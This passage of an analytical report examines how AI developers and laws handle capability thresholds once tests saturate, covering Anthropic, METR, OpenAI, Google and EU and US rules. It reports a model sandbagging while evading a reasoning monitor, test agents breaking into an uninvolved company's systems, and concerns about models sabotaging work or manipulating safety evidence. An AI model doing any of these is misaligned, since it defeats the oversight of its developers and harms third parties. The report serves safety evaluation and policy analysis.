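| Opus 4.6 survey, median | 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Opus 4.6 survey, mean | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Needed to double the pace | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Informal staff reports, November 2026 | 12 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

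The February survey was therefore far from the new threshold, even taken at face value. The November reports are above it, but if staff overestimate their speedup by a factor of 2, the true speedup is 6 and the overall pace is 1.7. Cotra also expects discoveries to get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, which would raise the speedup needed from 9 to perhaps 10. Staff estimates can show roughly how large the effect is, but not whether it is above or below 2.

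### How Anthropic measures its pace

To measure the pace of progress more directly, Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). According to the online explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic plots the models' scores against time and fits two straight lines that meet at a break. It measures acceleration as the slope after the break divided by the slope before it. Since October 2025 the index has risen by about 29 points a year, compared with about 15 before, a ratio of 1.9.

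The break matters because a single large jump can look like a faster pace. Suppose an index normally rises by 15 points a year, and one unusually large model adds another 10. That year's gain is 25 points, or 1.7 times the normal pace, but the next year's gain is 15 again. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) reanalyzes METR's published chart and finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well, while a jump with no later change in slope does not.

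AECI has the same ceiling problem as other combined indices. If the newest models saturate its hardest benchmarks, the measured slope after the break will be too low. The measurement is still more useful than a saturated suite, because hundreds of benchmarks are unlikely to reach their ceilings at the same time.

The measured pace also lags behind the research, because a model has no score until the company has trained it, and one or two new models are not enough to establish a slope. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimated a ratio of at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's November assessment, and about 1.7 in a later card for a Haiku model. Recent internal models raised the estimate to 1.9. Part of that rise may be real acceleration, but a slope fitted to a recent break would also rise as evidence for an earlier change came in.

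### Low risk, for two different reasons

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models the company had in mid-July. METR reviewed two parts of the report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, covers the danger that models might sabotage work or deceive their developers. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it removed nothing.

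METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. It attributed the low risk mainly to the limits of the models' capabilities, and less to safeguards or to training models to behave well. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

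The reassuring conclusion that Jurkovic and colleagues reached will weaken as models improve. If a model can't hide a complicated act of sabotage, it matters less whether anyone has proved that it wouldn't try. Anthropic's own case also begins with the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Someone has to keep testing that claim with tasks that the models still fail. Once the models pass those tasks, Anthropic will need better evidence about their behavior, which METR found lacking.

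Anthropic also kept its risk rating for automated research at low in August. It said that it had not met the threshold, but SiliconANGLE quotes it as "less confident in this assessment" than before, because its best internal tests were saturated. The public report put the acceleration from AI at less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a true figure above two plausible.

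METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. This was 0.03 below the threshold, a meaningless difference when the uncertainty is many times larger. Readers of the public version could easily have thought that Anthropic was safely below the threshold, when its own figures put it about level. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

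### METR's estimate of the pace

METR published a broader assessment on the same day, after its team had spent eleven weeks from August to October examining Anthropic's research. The team studied data on released and unreleased models, computing power, staff numbers and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

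Figures from Lorica and from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) show that the estimate varies a good deal with the method.

| Basis | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |
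| METR's overall judgement | about 2, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

All of these figures except the 1.4 leave a factor of two possible. METR said the result may be lower because the index understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or because those models were less closely tuned to benchmarks than their competitors. If Anthropic's tuning has since caught up, some of the apparent acceleration comes from that tuning rather than from more capable models.

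METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, the other 20% alone would have raised it to 1.2 times its old level. AI has then multiplied the pace by 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) derives the same figure from METR's estimates.

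This matters because Anthropic's policy sets the threshold at double the pace the company would expect without significant help from AI. On a strict reading, Anthropic would have to compare today's pace with 1.2, and METR's central estimates would put that pace below the threshold. On a looser reading, Anthropic could compare today's pace with that of earlier years, and AI would only need to have contributed substantially. Cotra reads the policy the looser way and thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, though she had not seen the unredacted assessment.

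The published index is only part of METR's case. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR also found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can check how well two lines fit a chart, but they have to trust METR's judgement about what caused the acceleration. That judgement deserves some weight because METR took no payment from Anthropic and disclosed where the redactions had affected its argument. It would deserve more weight if a second group with the same access had reached its own estimate.

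### A threshold met in advance

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public during these weeks, and it described the threshold in its filings with the US securities regulator. On 26 October it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ...".

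The announcement did not apply to any current model. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the previous day, Anthropic said it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. It also thought Mythos 5.2 was not close to replacing its whole research staff. Zinner points out that the announcement is compatible with the system card, because the card covers a single model while the announcement concerns where the company's research is heading.

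Anthropic has good reason to act on a forecast, because if it waited for several new models to confirm a faster trend, the research behind them would be finished before it strengthened any safeguards. For the same reason, it prepared ASL-3 before it had a model that needed it. In 2025, though, being unable to rule out the threshold was enough for Anthropic to bring in the safeguards. Under the 2026 policy, it has to determine that it has met the threshold, and until it does, an unresolved threshold counts as not met. If Anthropic had applied Kaplan's rule in August, when it described a more than twofold acceleration as plausible in a private report, it would have acted about three months earlier.

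A forecast is also harder to check than a test or a trend. Anthropic has not said which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. METR saw forecasts for future models but could not publish them. If Anthropic gave an outside evaluator sealed forecasts to open on a set date, others could at least check their accuracy later. For now, the announcement is more credible than an equally unsupported statement that the threshold had not been met, because a company about to sell shares has little reason to exaggerate a danger in its own work.

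The decision also requires less of Anthropic than it would have under the old policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that reaching this threshold commits the company to pursuing the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. The company plans to do ambitious security research, keep records of all critical development work so that AI systems can search them for threats, and run internal attacks on its safeguards that find more weaknesses than outside bug bounty hunters do. Anthropic describes the roadmap's goals as public targets, not hard commitments.

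Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are stricter. They call for a strong argument that even attackers backed by the most capable states could not steal the models' weights, and that the models have no dangerous goals. Anthropic also warns that AI systems might by then do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and could manipulate the evidence. It says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own.

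When Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had met the weapons threshold, it released the model with ASL-3 safeguards. On 10 November 2026, it said that it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the research threshold and would publish further reports.

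## OpenAI and Google: safeguards before a threshold is confirmed

Two months after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, OpenAI adopted the same rule and began adding safeguards before confirming whether a model had crossed a threshold. Google sets an alert level some way below each threshold and runs more tests when a model reaches that level.

### The High and Critical levels

OpenAI's policy sets two thresholds for each dangerous capability it tracks. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented routes. In biology, a model with High capability could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat, while a model with Critical capability could help an expert create a new and highly dangerous threat, or do all the work without people.

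Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis from April 2025, a High model in biology or cybersecurity needs both security controls and protection against misuse, while one in AI self-improvement needs only security controls. At that time, OpenAI had not specified its response to a Critical model.

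### The dispute over o3

In 2025 OpenAI said that several biology tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of the High level, but it still treated o3 as below that level. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, objected that the results pointed the other way. OpenAI reported four tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. It described the first as close to saturation, and on the other three o3 matched or clearly beat human experts. Because o3 did well on all four, none of them could rule out that it had reached the High level.

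OpenAI may still have been right about o3, since answering questions about a failed experiment is easier than guiding a novice through months of laboratory work. One commenter defended high thresholds on similar grounds, arguing that the tests do not require long-term memory or learning on the job, which he thought explained much of the gap between benchmark scores and practical usefulness. But OpenAI did not explain how the scores led to its conclusion, or which scores would have changed it. If even a perfect score would not have counted as evidence of danger, OpenAI could have used the tests only as evidence of safety.

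Stein-Perlman made the same complaint about Google and Anthropic, and thought it should be easy to state such results in advance. The closest thing to a general reply comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) calls clear thresholds for extreme cyber risk inherently difficult to set, because defenders keep fixing old flaws while new ones appear. That is a good reason to revise thresholds often, but not to keep the current ones unpublished.

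### High as a precaution

In July 2025 OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer for its user, as High in biology. The company had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice in the way the High threshold describes. A month earlier, as its models approached that threshold, OpenAI had set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and tighter security.

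OpenAI made the same decision about cybersecurity in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It could not rule out that the model had reached the High level, so it treated the model as High. OpenAI has since retired two of the tests it used for that level, staged hacking exercises and a benchmark called CVE-Bench, because models had saturated them. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company trains models it treats as High to refuse harmful requests, runs classifiers that screen for misuse, and looks for abuse afterwards. It has strengthened these safeguards with each later release.

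OpenAI also rated GPT-6 Astra High in biology as a precaution, but this time it published a threshold, based on human experts' performance, for each of the four tests behind the decision. Because Astra refuses some questions, OpenAI also reports the score it would have if every refusal counted as a correct answer.

| Biology test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as right |
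|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published lab procedures | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Hands-on knowledge | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36% | 48% | 63% |

Astra's two scores on the third test correspond to 38 right answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers out of 60 questions. Its real level is therefore between 63% and 90%, a range that includes the threshold. Astra got 86% of the questions it answered right (38 out of 44), and would have scored the same overall if it had done equally well on the ones it refused. Astra is therefore above two of the thresholds, probably above a third and below the fourth. OpenAI thinks the last two tests in the table may be saturated and is considering retiring them. It also says laboratory studies could still change the classification.

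This partly answers Stein-Perlman's objection, since anyone can now compare the scores with the thresholds. OpenAI still does not say how many of the four thresholds a model must exceed to count as High. On a test of AI research skills, Astra's score was equivalent to fixing 32 of 41 real faults in OpenAI's experiments. OpenAI describes this as below its High threshold, but the text does not say what that threshold is. It must be more than 32 faults and at most 41, which leaves little room for a margin between Astra's score and the threshold.

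The tests for the Critical level in biology are much harder, and Astra is below the threshold on all four. Its best score on one was 0.45, against a threshold of 0.75. These tests can still rule out Critical capability, although OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary and based most of them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

A failed test is also weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability, because Astra is better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol at hiding deliberate failure. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. The monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch Astra failing on purpose without being told to. It reported no sign that Astra had done this in the biology tests.

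### How OpenAI assessed the Critical level in cybersecurity

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and turn them into working attacks, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. The test results were only a few days old. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training.

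OpenAI confirmed the classification on 1 September. If it had waited until then to act, staff could have used the model for another 25 days under the weaker controls.

Benchmarks alone could not have settled the question. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different one and used that instead. Better evidence came from OpenAI's experts, who had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system. They supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas or directions. Astra gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours. It took 29 hours to break out of a version of the browser that turned out to lack some of the normal protections, and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release.

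These successes are strong evidence, but they involved only two systems, and the definition requires "many". Irregular, a security lab that tests models for AI companies, did not see Astra successfully attack a fully hardened target. Astra also solved none of Irregular's seven "Elite" challenges, though with so few attempts its true success rate on such challenges could be as high as 35%, at 95% confidence. OpenAI therefore still had to use judgement to confirm the threshold, and it chose the more cautious reading.

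### Google's alert thresholds

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, defines critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. Google sets an alert threshold below each level. The threshold should be low enough that a model reaches it before the critical level, even if capabilities keep rising until the next full assessment. The distance between the two is the safety buffer.

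When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which usually includes safeguards. If Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, it may move the alert threshold instead.

Version 3.1 also adds tracked capability levels, which lie below the critical ones and cover significant but less severe risks. It includes these levels for weapons and for AI research and misalignment, but not yet for cybersecurity. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the new version also requires stronger security against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups for models with dangerous misuse capabilities.

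Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes an early case in which a model crossed the alert threshold for helping attackers, but further assessment put it below the critical level. The tests included hacking exercises at three levels of difficulty and eight challenges on separate skills, such as gathering information about a target. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks in February 2026, as Gemini 3 Pro had before it. Google again found that the model had not reached the critical level, and kept its safeguards in place.

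Once every new model sets off an alert, the alert is saturated and no longer distinguishes a model just above the alert threshold from one just below the critical level. Only the follow-up assessment can then tell them apart. If those tests reach their ceiling too, it is unclear how Google's framework applies. Its rules for accepting a risk cover models that have reached a critical level and models that have not, but there is no separate rule for a model that Google cannot place in either group.

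### How quickly progress uses up a margin

Suppose a company sets the critical level at hacking tasks that take an expert 8 hours and the alert level at tasks that take 4 hours. It tests every six months, and its latest model falls just short of the alert level. The table shows what happens by the next round of testing if the length of the tasks its models can handle keeps doubling at a steady rate.

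| Doubling time | Level at the next test | Time until models reach the critical level | Highest alert that would have given warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 6.7 hours | 8 months | 4.8 hours |
| 6 months | 8 hours | 6 months | 4 hours |
| 3.6 months | 12.7 hours | 3.6 months | 2.5 hours |

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a doubling time of eight months for some capabilities, and at that rate the margin is wide enough. At 3.6 months, the recent doubling time reported for METR's time horizons, the company's models would be above the critical level for more than two months before anyone tested them again. The company could lower the alert to 2.5 hours or test more often. Google's framework allows for both when progress speeds up.

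Real progress comes in jumps, so a margin is less reliable than the table suggests. GPT-5.6 Sol broke into one of the 22 targets in OpenAI's Sandbox Bench, and Astra broke into ten. If the alert were set at five targets and the critical level at nine, no released OpenAI model would have landed in that seemingly comfortable margin. Testing unfinished versions of each model during training would help, and Google says it does this.

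A margin also has to cover mistakes in the testing. Stein-Perlman points out that Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then about 0.72 after it allowed the model several attempts. A change in the scoring rule could shift the result by more than most margins, even if the model stayed the same.

### The assessment of Gemini 4

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model against critical levels for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Outside testers examined the first three risks, which all involve misuse. The report's weapons section also covers whether the model recognised the tests or underperformed on purpose.

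Google found no significant acceleration of the AI research process as a whole. Some parts are becoming automated, but people remain involved. Like Anthropic, Google can use evidence about its own pace of research as well as test scores under its framework. Google reasons that outsiders are unlikely to put more effort into speeding up AI research than its staff do, so its experience is a fair guide to what its models can achieve. It doesn't make that assumption about misuse, where an attacker may work harder than the testers to draw out a dangerous ability.

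On 28 October, four weeks after unveiling Argon, Google announced a stronger model. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) describes the model's cyber capabilities as state of the art. A company that releases models this quickly has to run tests for new models as well as at regular intervals. Google's framework requires a new full assessment if a later version is meaningfully more capable and the gain could undermine the case that its risks are acceptable.

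### What precaution costs legitimate users

If a company wrongly treats a model as dangerous, much of the harm falls on its users. Suppose one request in a thousand is malicious, and the safeguards block 90% of malicious requests and 2% of legitimate ones. Out of 100,000 requests, they would block 90 malicious ones and about 2,000 legitimate ones. Blocking that many legitimate requests may be justified if the model could help cause a catastrophe, but if the model is below the threshold, the safeguards prevent little or no serious harm.

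Astra's biology results give some idea of how much these safeguards hinder legitimate research. The gap between its two scores on unpublished lab procedures implies that it refused about 15% of the questions. Scientists based those questions on procedures from their own work, so many of the refusals would probably have frustrated an ordinary researcher.

In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders often need the same help. At launch, OpenAI allowed Astra to review code and fix flaws, but not to build a sample attack, which defenders use to check whether a flaw is real. OpenAI warned that its monitoring could also interrupt long tasks that had nothing to do with security. ChatGPT users can review a paused action and continue, but a task run through the API stops. The company said it expected more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted.

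One way to reduce the burden of these safeguards is to give trusted users fewer restrictions. OpenAI planned to do this through a programme for defenders called Daybreak. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that Google gave Argon first to a selected group of defenders, without the usual cyber restrictions. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* lists more than 650 partners in its programme. They must give access only to their security staff and use protections such as multi-factor authentication. This helps organisations that have a security team, but does little for a lone researcher or a small company that can't join.

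### Harder and more realistic cyber tests

Better tests would reduce the need for precaution, but cyber testers have struggled to keep up. David Slater of the security company Armadin says in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (July 2026) that his company's agents surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. By the end of 2025, Armadin had concluded that these benchmarks were "useless". Most of them used isolated tasks, such as a staged puzzle or an already-fixed flaw. Slater wants tests that resemble real company networks, require long attacks, and measure how much time and money an attack takes.

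Irregular, Wiz and Vals AI have built tests of this kind. OpenAI's reported results for Astra show how much room the newer tests leave for higher scores.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench: working out what a program does without its source code, up to four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| CyScenarioBench: long attacks, solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| ExploitGym: turning known flaws into working attacks | 30.3% | 42.4% |
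| FrontierCyber: attacks on real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Elite challenges in FrontierCyber | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

OpenAI first included SRE-Bench in Astra's system card, and Astra already nearly saturated it when allowed four attempts. FrontierCyber is more useful for now because it clearly separates the two models and its hardest challenges could still show a further advance.

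Realistic tests can also be dangerous. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI agents that were attempting ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had no part in the test. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to improve security. It tested Astra on a version of ExploitGym that stays offline, which makes an escape harder but also makes the test less like an attack on a real network.

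## Laws and codes when no test can settle a threshold

Apart from the companies' own policies, four public texts bear on models that tests can't place above or below a threshold: the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and laws in California, New York and Illinois. All four leave the company to set its own capability thresholds, and they differ mainly in what the company has to show before it can release a model.

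### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to do so, and providers choose whether to rely on it. A provider that does must set risk tiers for four dangers: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also set tiers for other risks, though for some of these it can use other criteria instead. The provider has to define the tiers by what models can do, make them measurable, and include at least one that its model has not reached.

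That last condition is hard to meet with a saturated suite. In the earlier example, the threshold for network break-ins is forty hours and the suite stops at eight. If forty hours is the provider's highest tier, a model that solves the whole suite may already have reached it, so the provider can't say that any tier is still unreached. Adding a tier at four hundred hours would probably satisfy the wording, but the provider still wouldn't know whether the model had reached the forty-hour tier.

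The provider must also add a safety margin that accounts for later gains in ability, weak elicitation, the track record of similar assessments, and safeguards that attackers get around. The provider chooses the size of the margin, which must be "appropriate for the systemic risk". If the threshold were forty hours, a provider with a twofold margin would act at twenty hours and one with a fivefold margin at eight. METR's lower bound of 8.5 hours for Claude Mythos Preview would make only the second provider act.

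A provider may go ahead only once it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model as necessary, and assess the risks again. The provider also sends the EU's AI Office a detailed justification, including the margins it used and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. So even if a threshold is unresolved, the provider needs positive reasons to think the risk is acceptable, though strong safeguards could be one of them.

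CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable but must do so in advance, which stops them from adjusting their standards just before a release. This protection is limited, because a provider may still change its tiers if it records what it changed and why, and gives the AI Office access to the new version within five business days.

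One of the chapter's ten commitments covers some of the effects of saturation, though none mentions it by name. It requires a provider to update its report if new developments seriously undermine the validity of its evaluations, or if much better methods appear. Discovering that a model had memorized the answers to a test would meet the first condition, and a harder successor to a saturated test might meet the second.

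The rules for models that are "similarly safe or safer" are more vulnerable. If a new model is no more dangerous than one the provider has already assessed, the provider can skip some of the work, including six-monthly updates of its report and free access for outside evaluators. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. But suppose the old model's ability is five logits above the difficulty of a benchmark's questions and the new model's is eight. On the logistic curve they score 99.3% and 99.97%, a difference of about three questions in 500, which a provider could easily attribute to chance. On a task eight logits harder than the benchmark, the old model would succeed 5% of the time and the new one 50%.

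The Code partly protects against this. The benchmarks must be at least state of the art, and the provider must know of no other reason to expect more risk and must leave a wide margin for measurement error. A provider that took these conditions seriously would not rely on a saturated benchmark, but it would be simpler to exclude such benchmarks outright. Another exemption avoids the problem because it lets providers skip the security rules for a model only if its capabilities are inferior to those of a model that anyone can download, and a tie at the ceiling can't show that.

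### The three state laws

California's SB 53 places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework that describes the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The full text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

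The developer chooses both the thresholds and the tests. It doesn't have to leave a safety margin or find that a model is below a threshold before releasing it. With each new model it publishes a summary of its risk assessments, their results, and how far outsiders took part.

When tests can't settle whether a model is above a threshold, a company's legal duty depends on its own framework. If the company has promised safeguards once its tests show that a model is above the threshold, it can release a model without them even if the model solves the whole eight-hour suite. If it has promised safeguards unless its tests rule the threshold out, it has to apply them, and California can fine it up to $1 million if it doesn't. Because the law enforces whichever default the company wrote down, companies have a reason to choose the weaker one. A company can also change its default later if it publishes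 the new version with a justification within 30 days.

If the state disagrees with a company's reading of its tests, the attorney general has to go to court. In an American civil case, the side that sues normally has to prove its claim, so an unresolved threshold favors the company. The same California law shifts the burden to the company in whistleblower cases, but not in disputes over capability thresholds. Once an employee has shown that whistleblowing contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action anyway.

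The most useful provision for unresolved results is probably the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that declared its model to be below a threshold based on a saturated test suite would risk breaking the law. The law makes an exception for statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, but such a claim is hardly reasonable if the company knows that its tests can't support it. The company would be much safer saying only that it had not determined the model to be above the threshold, though a hurried reader might take that to mean the model was below it.

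New York's law is nearly identical on these points. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version, which closely follows California's, on 27 March 2026. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, developers must describe "in detail" how they handle their thresholds, and fines for repeat violations can reach $3 million.

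Legislators in both states had considered stricter wording. An earlier New York bill, also published by the New York State Senate, would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and to put in place appropriate safeguards against an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In California, committee amendments described by the California State Assembly would have required developers to disclose when a model exceeded a threshold. The New York wording would have helped more with unresolved thresholds, because a risk can be unreasonable before anyone has shown that a model is above a threshold. The California wording would not have required disclosure until the developer knew that the model had exceeded the threshold.

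Illinois went further than either state in checking what developers do. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it requires annual independent audits, which the other two laws do not. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records a vote of 110 to 0 for the bill in the Illinois House. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, developers must publish a framework and hire an auditor starting in January 2028. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, sees unredacted documents, and reports whether the developer has substantially complied.

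The clause on thresholds is the same as California's, so the auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework, not whether the thresholds or tests are good. If the framework treats an unresolved threshold as uncrossed, a company could pass its audit without knowing how capable its model is. But the audit also covers the ban on misleading statements, so an auditor could object to a claim that rests on a saturated test suite. This may be the best check in any of the three laws, because the auditor can see the full results and doesn't have to wait for a lawsuit.

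| | EU code | California and New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the thresholds | Provider | Developer | Developer |
| Safety margin | Required, size left to the provider | Not required | Not required |
| Finding needed before release | Risks are acceptable | None | None |
| If a threshold is unresolved | Provider must still justify going ahead | Developer follows its own framework | Developer follows its own framework |
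| Outside check | AI Office receives the justification | Attorney general can sue | Annual audit from 2028 |

### A third possible finding

These rules would be easier to apply if evaluators could report a threshold as unresolved instead of having to choose between crossed and not crossed. The following illustration uses METR's interval of 8.5 to 55 hours for Mythos Preview and three invented thresholds. The finding is "crossed" if the whole interval is above the threshold, "not crossed" if the whole interval is below it, and "unresolved" if the threshold falls within the interval.

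| Invented threshold | Finding from the interval alone | Finding if the upper end needs real failures |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | Crossed | Crossed |
| 40 hours | Unresolved | Unresolved |
| 60 hours | Not crossed | Unresolved |

Any such rule would also need the condition in the last column, because the upper end of METR's interval comes from extending a curve past its longest tasks. An evaluator should report "not crossed" only if the model, after good elicitation, has failed tasks at or below the level of the threshold.

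Whether a company should add safeguards after an unresolved finding depends on the burden they impose and the harm they prevent. Suppose the burden is 1 unit, and releasing a model over the threshold without safeguards does 20 units of harm. If p is the chance that the model is over the threshold, and the safeguards prevent all of the harm, they are worthwhile when 20p is greater than 1, so p must be above 5%. If they prevent only half of the harm, p must be above 10%.

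### Whose assumptions count

A test near its ceiling can't supply p. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that METR's result rules out horizons below 8.5 hours and fits all longer ones equally well. The table shows what four imaginary forecasters would conclude about the forty-hour threshold. The last column shows their conclusions if a harder suite had measured the model at 20 hours, with a standard deviation of a factor of 1.3 on a logarithmic scale.

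| Horizon expected before the test | Chance of being over 40 hours, existing suite | Chance of being over 40 hours, harder suite |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, give or take a factor of 1.5 | 1.3% | less than 0.1% |
| 16 hours, give or take a factor of 2 | 11% | 0.2% |
| 32 hours, give or take a factor of 2 | 38% | 0.5% |
| Anything from 1 to 1,000 hours, evenly spread on a log scale | 68% | 0.4% |

All four forecasters have seen the same results from the existing suite, but the first would do without the safeguards and the other three would want them. The first two expected the same horizon and differed only in how sure they were. With the harder suite, all four agree that the model is very probably below the threshold and that the safeguards would not be worth using.

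A rule based on the chance of being over a threshold therefore has to specify whose estimate counts. The developer knows most about its model, but it also pays for the safeguards, so it has a reason to estimate low. A regulator or a panel of outside forecasters has less to gain from a low estimate but also knows less about the model. Whoever makes the forecast should commit to it before the results come in, because afterwards anyone can choose assumptions that give the answer they want.

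The European code already requires providers to make forecasts that could serve this purpose. For each risk with tiers, a provider must estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier its models have reached. The estimate can be a probability distribution, and the provider must explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

For example, a provider might forecast a 30% chance of passing the next tier by June, and its June model might get full marks on every test. If any model near that level would get full marks, whether or not it had passed the tier, the chance that the June model has passed is still 30%. If half of the models below the tier would have failed something, the chance rises to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or 46%. Both figures are far above 5%, so the provider's own forecast would be enough to justify safeguards.

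The forecasts do not currently trigger safeguards in this way. Samwald and colleagues come close by asking providers to act when they can foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable. A fixed trigger would tempt providers to forecast late dates, so the AI Office would need to compare old forecasts with what happened and give less weight to providers that repeatedly forecast dates that were too late.

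### Proposals for better rules

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart argue that developers should state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, including which attacks they have considered, how well the test tasks represent real ones, and whether the testers drew out the model's full ability. A company that tests a model on tasks of up to eight hours and claims it is below a forty-hour threshold would have to explain why it expects the model to fail somewhere in between. This takes little effort, works even when nobody has a harder test, and lets outsiders challenge the weakest step in the company's reasoning.

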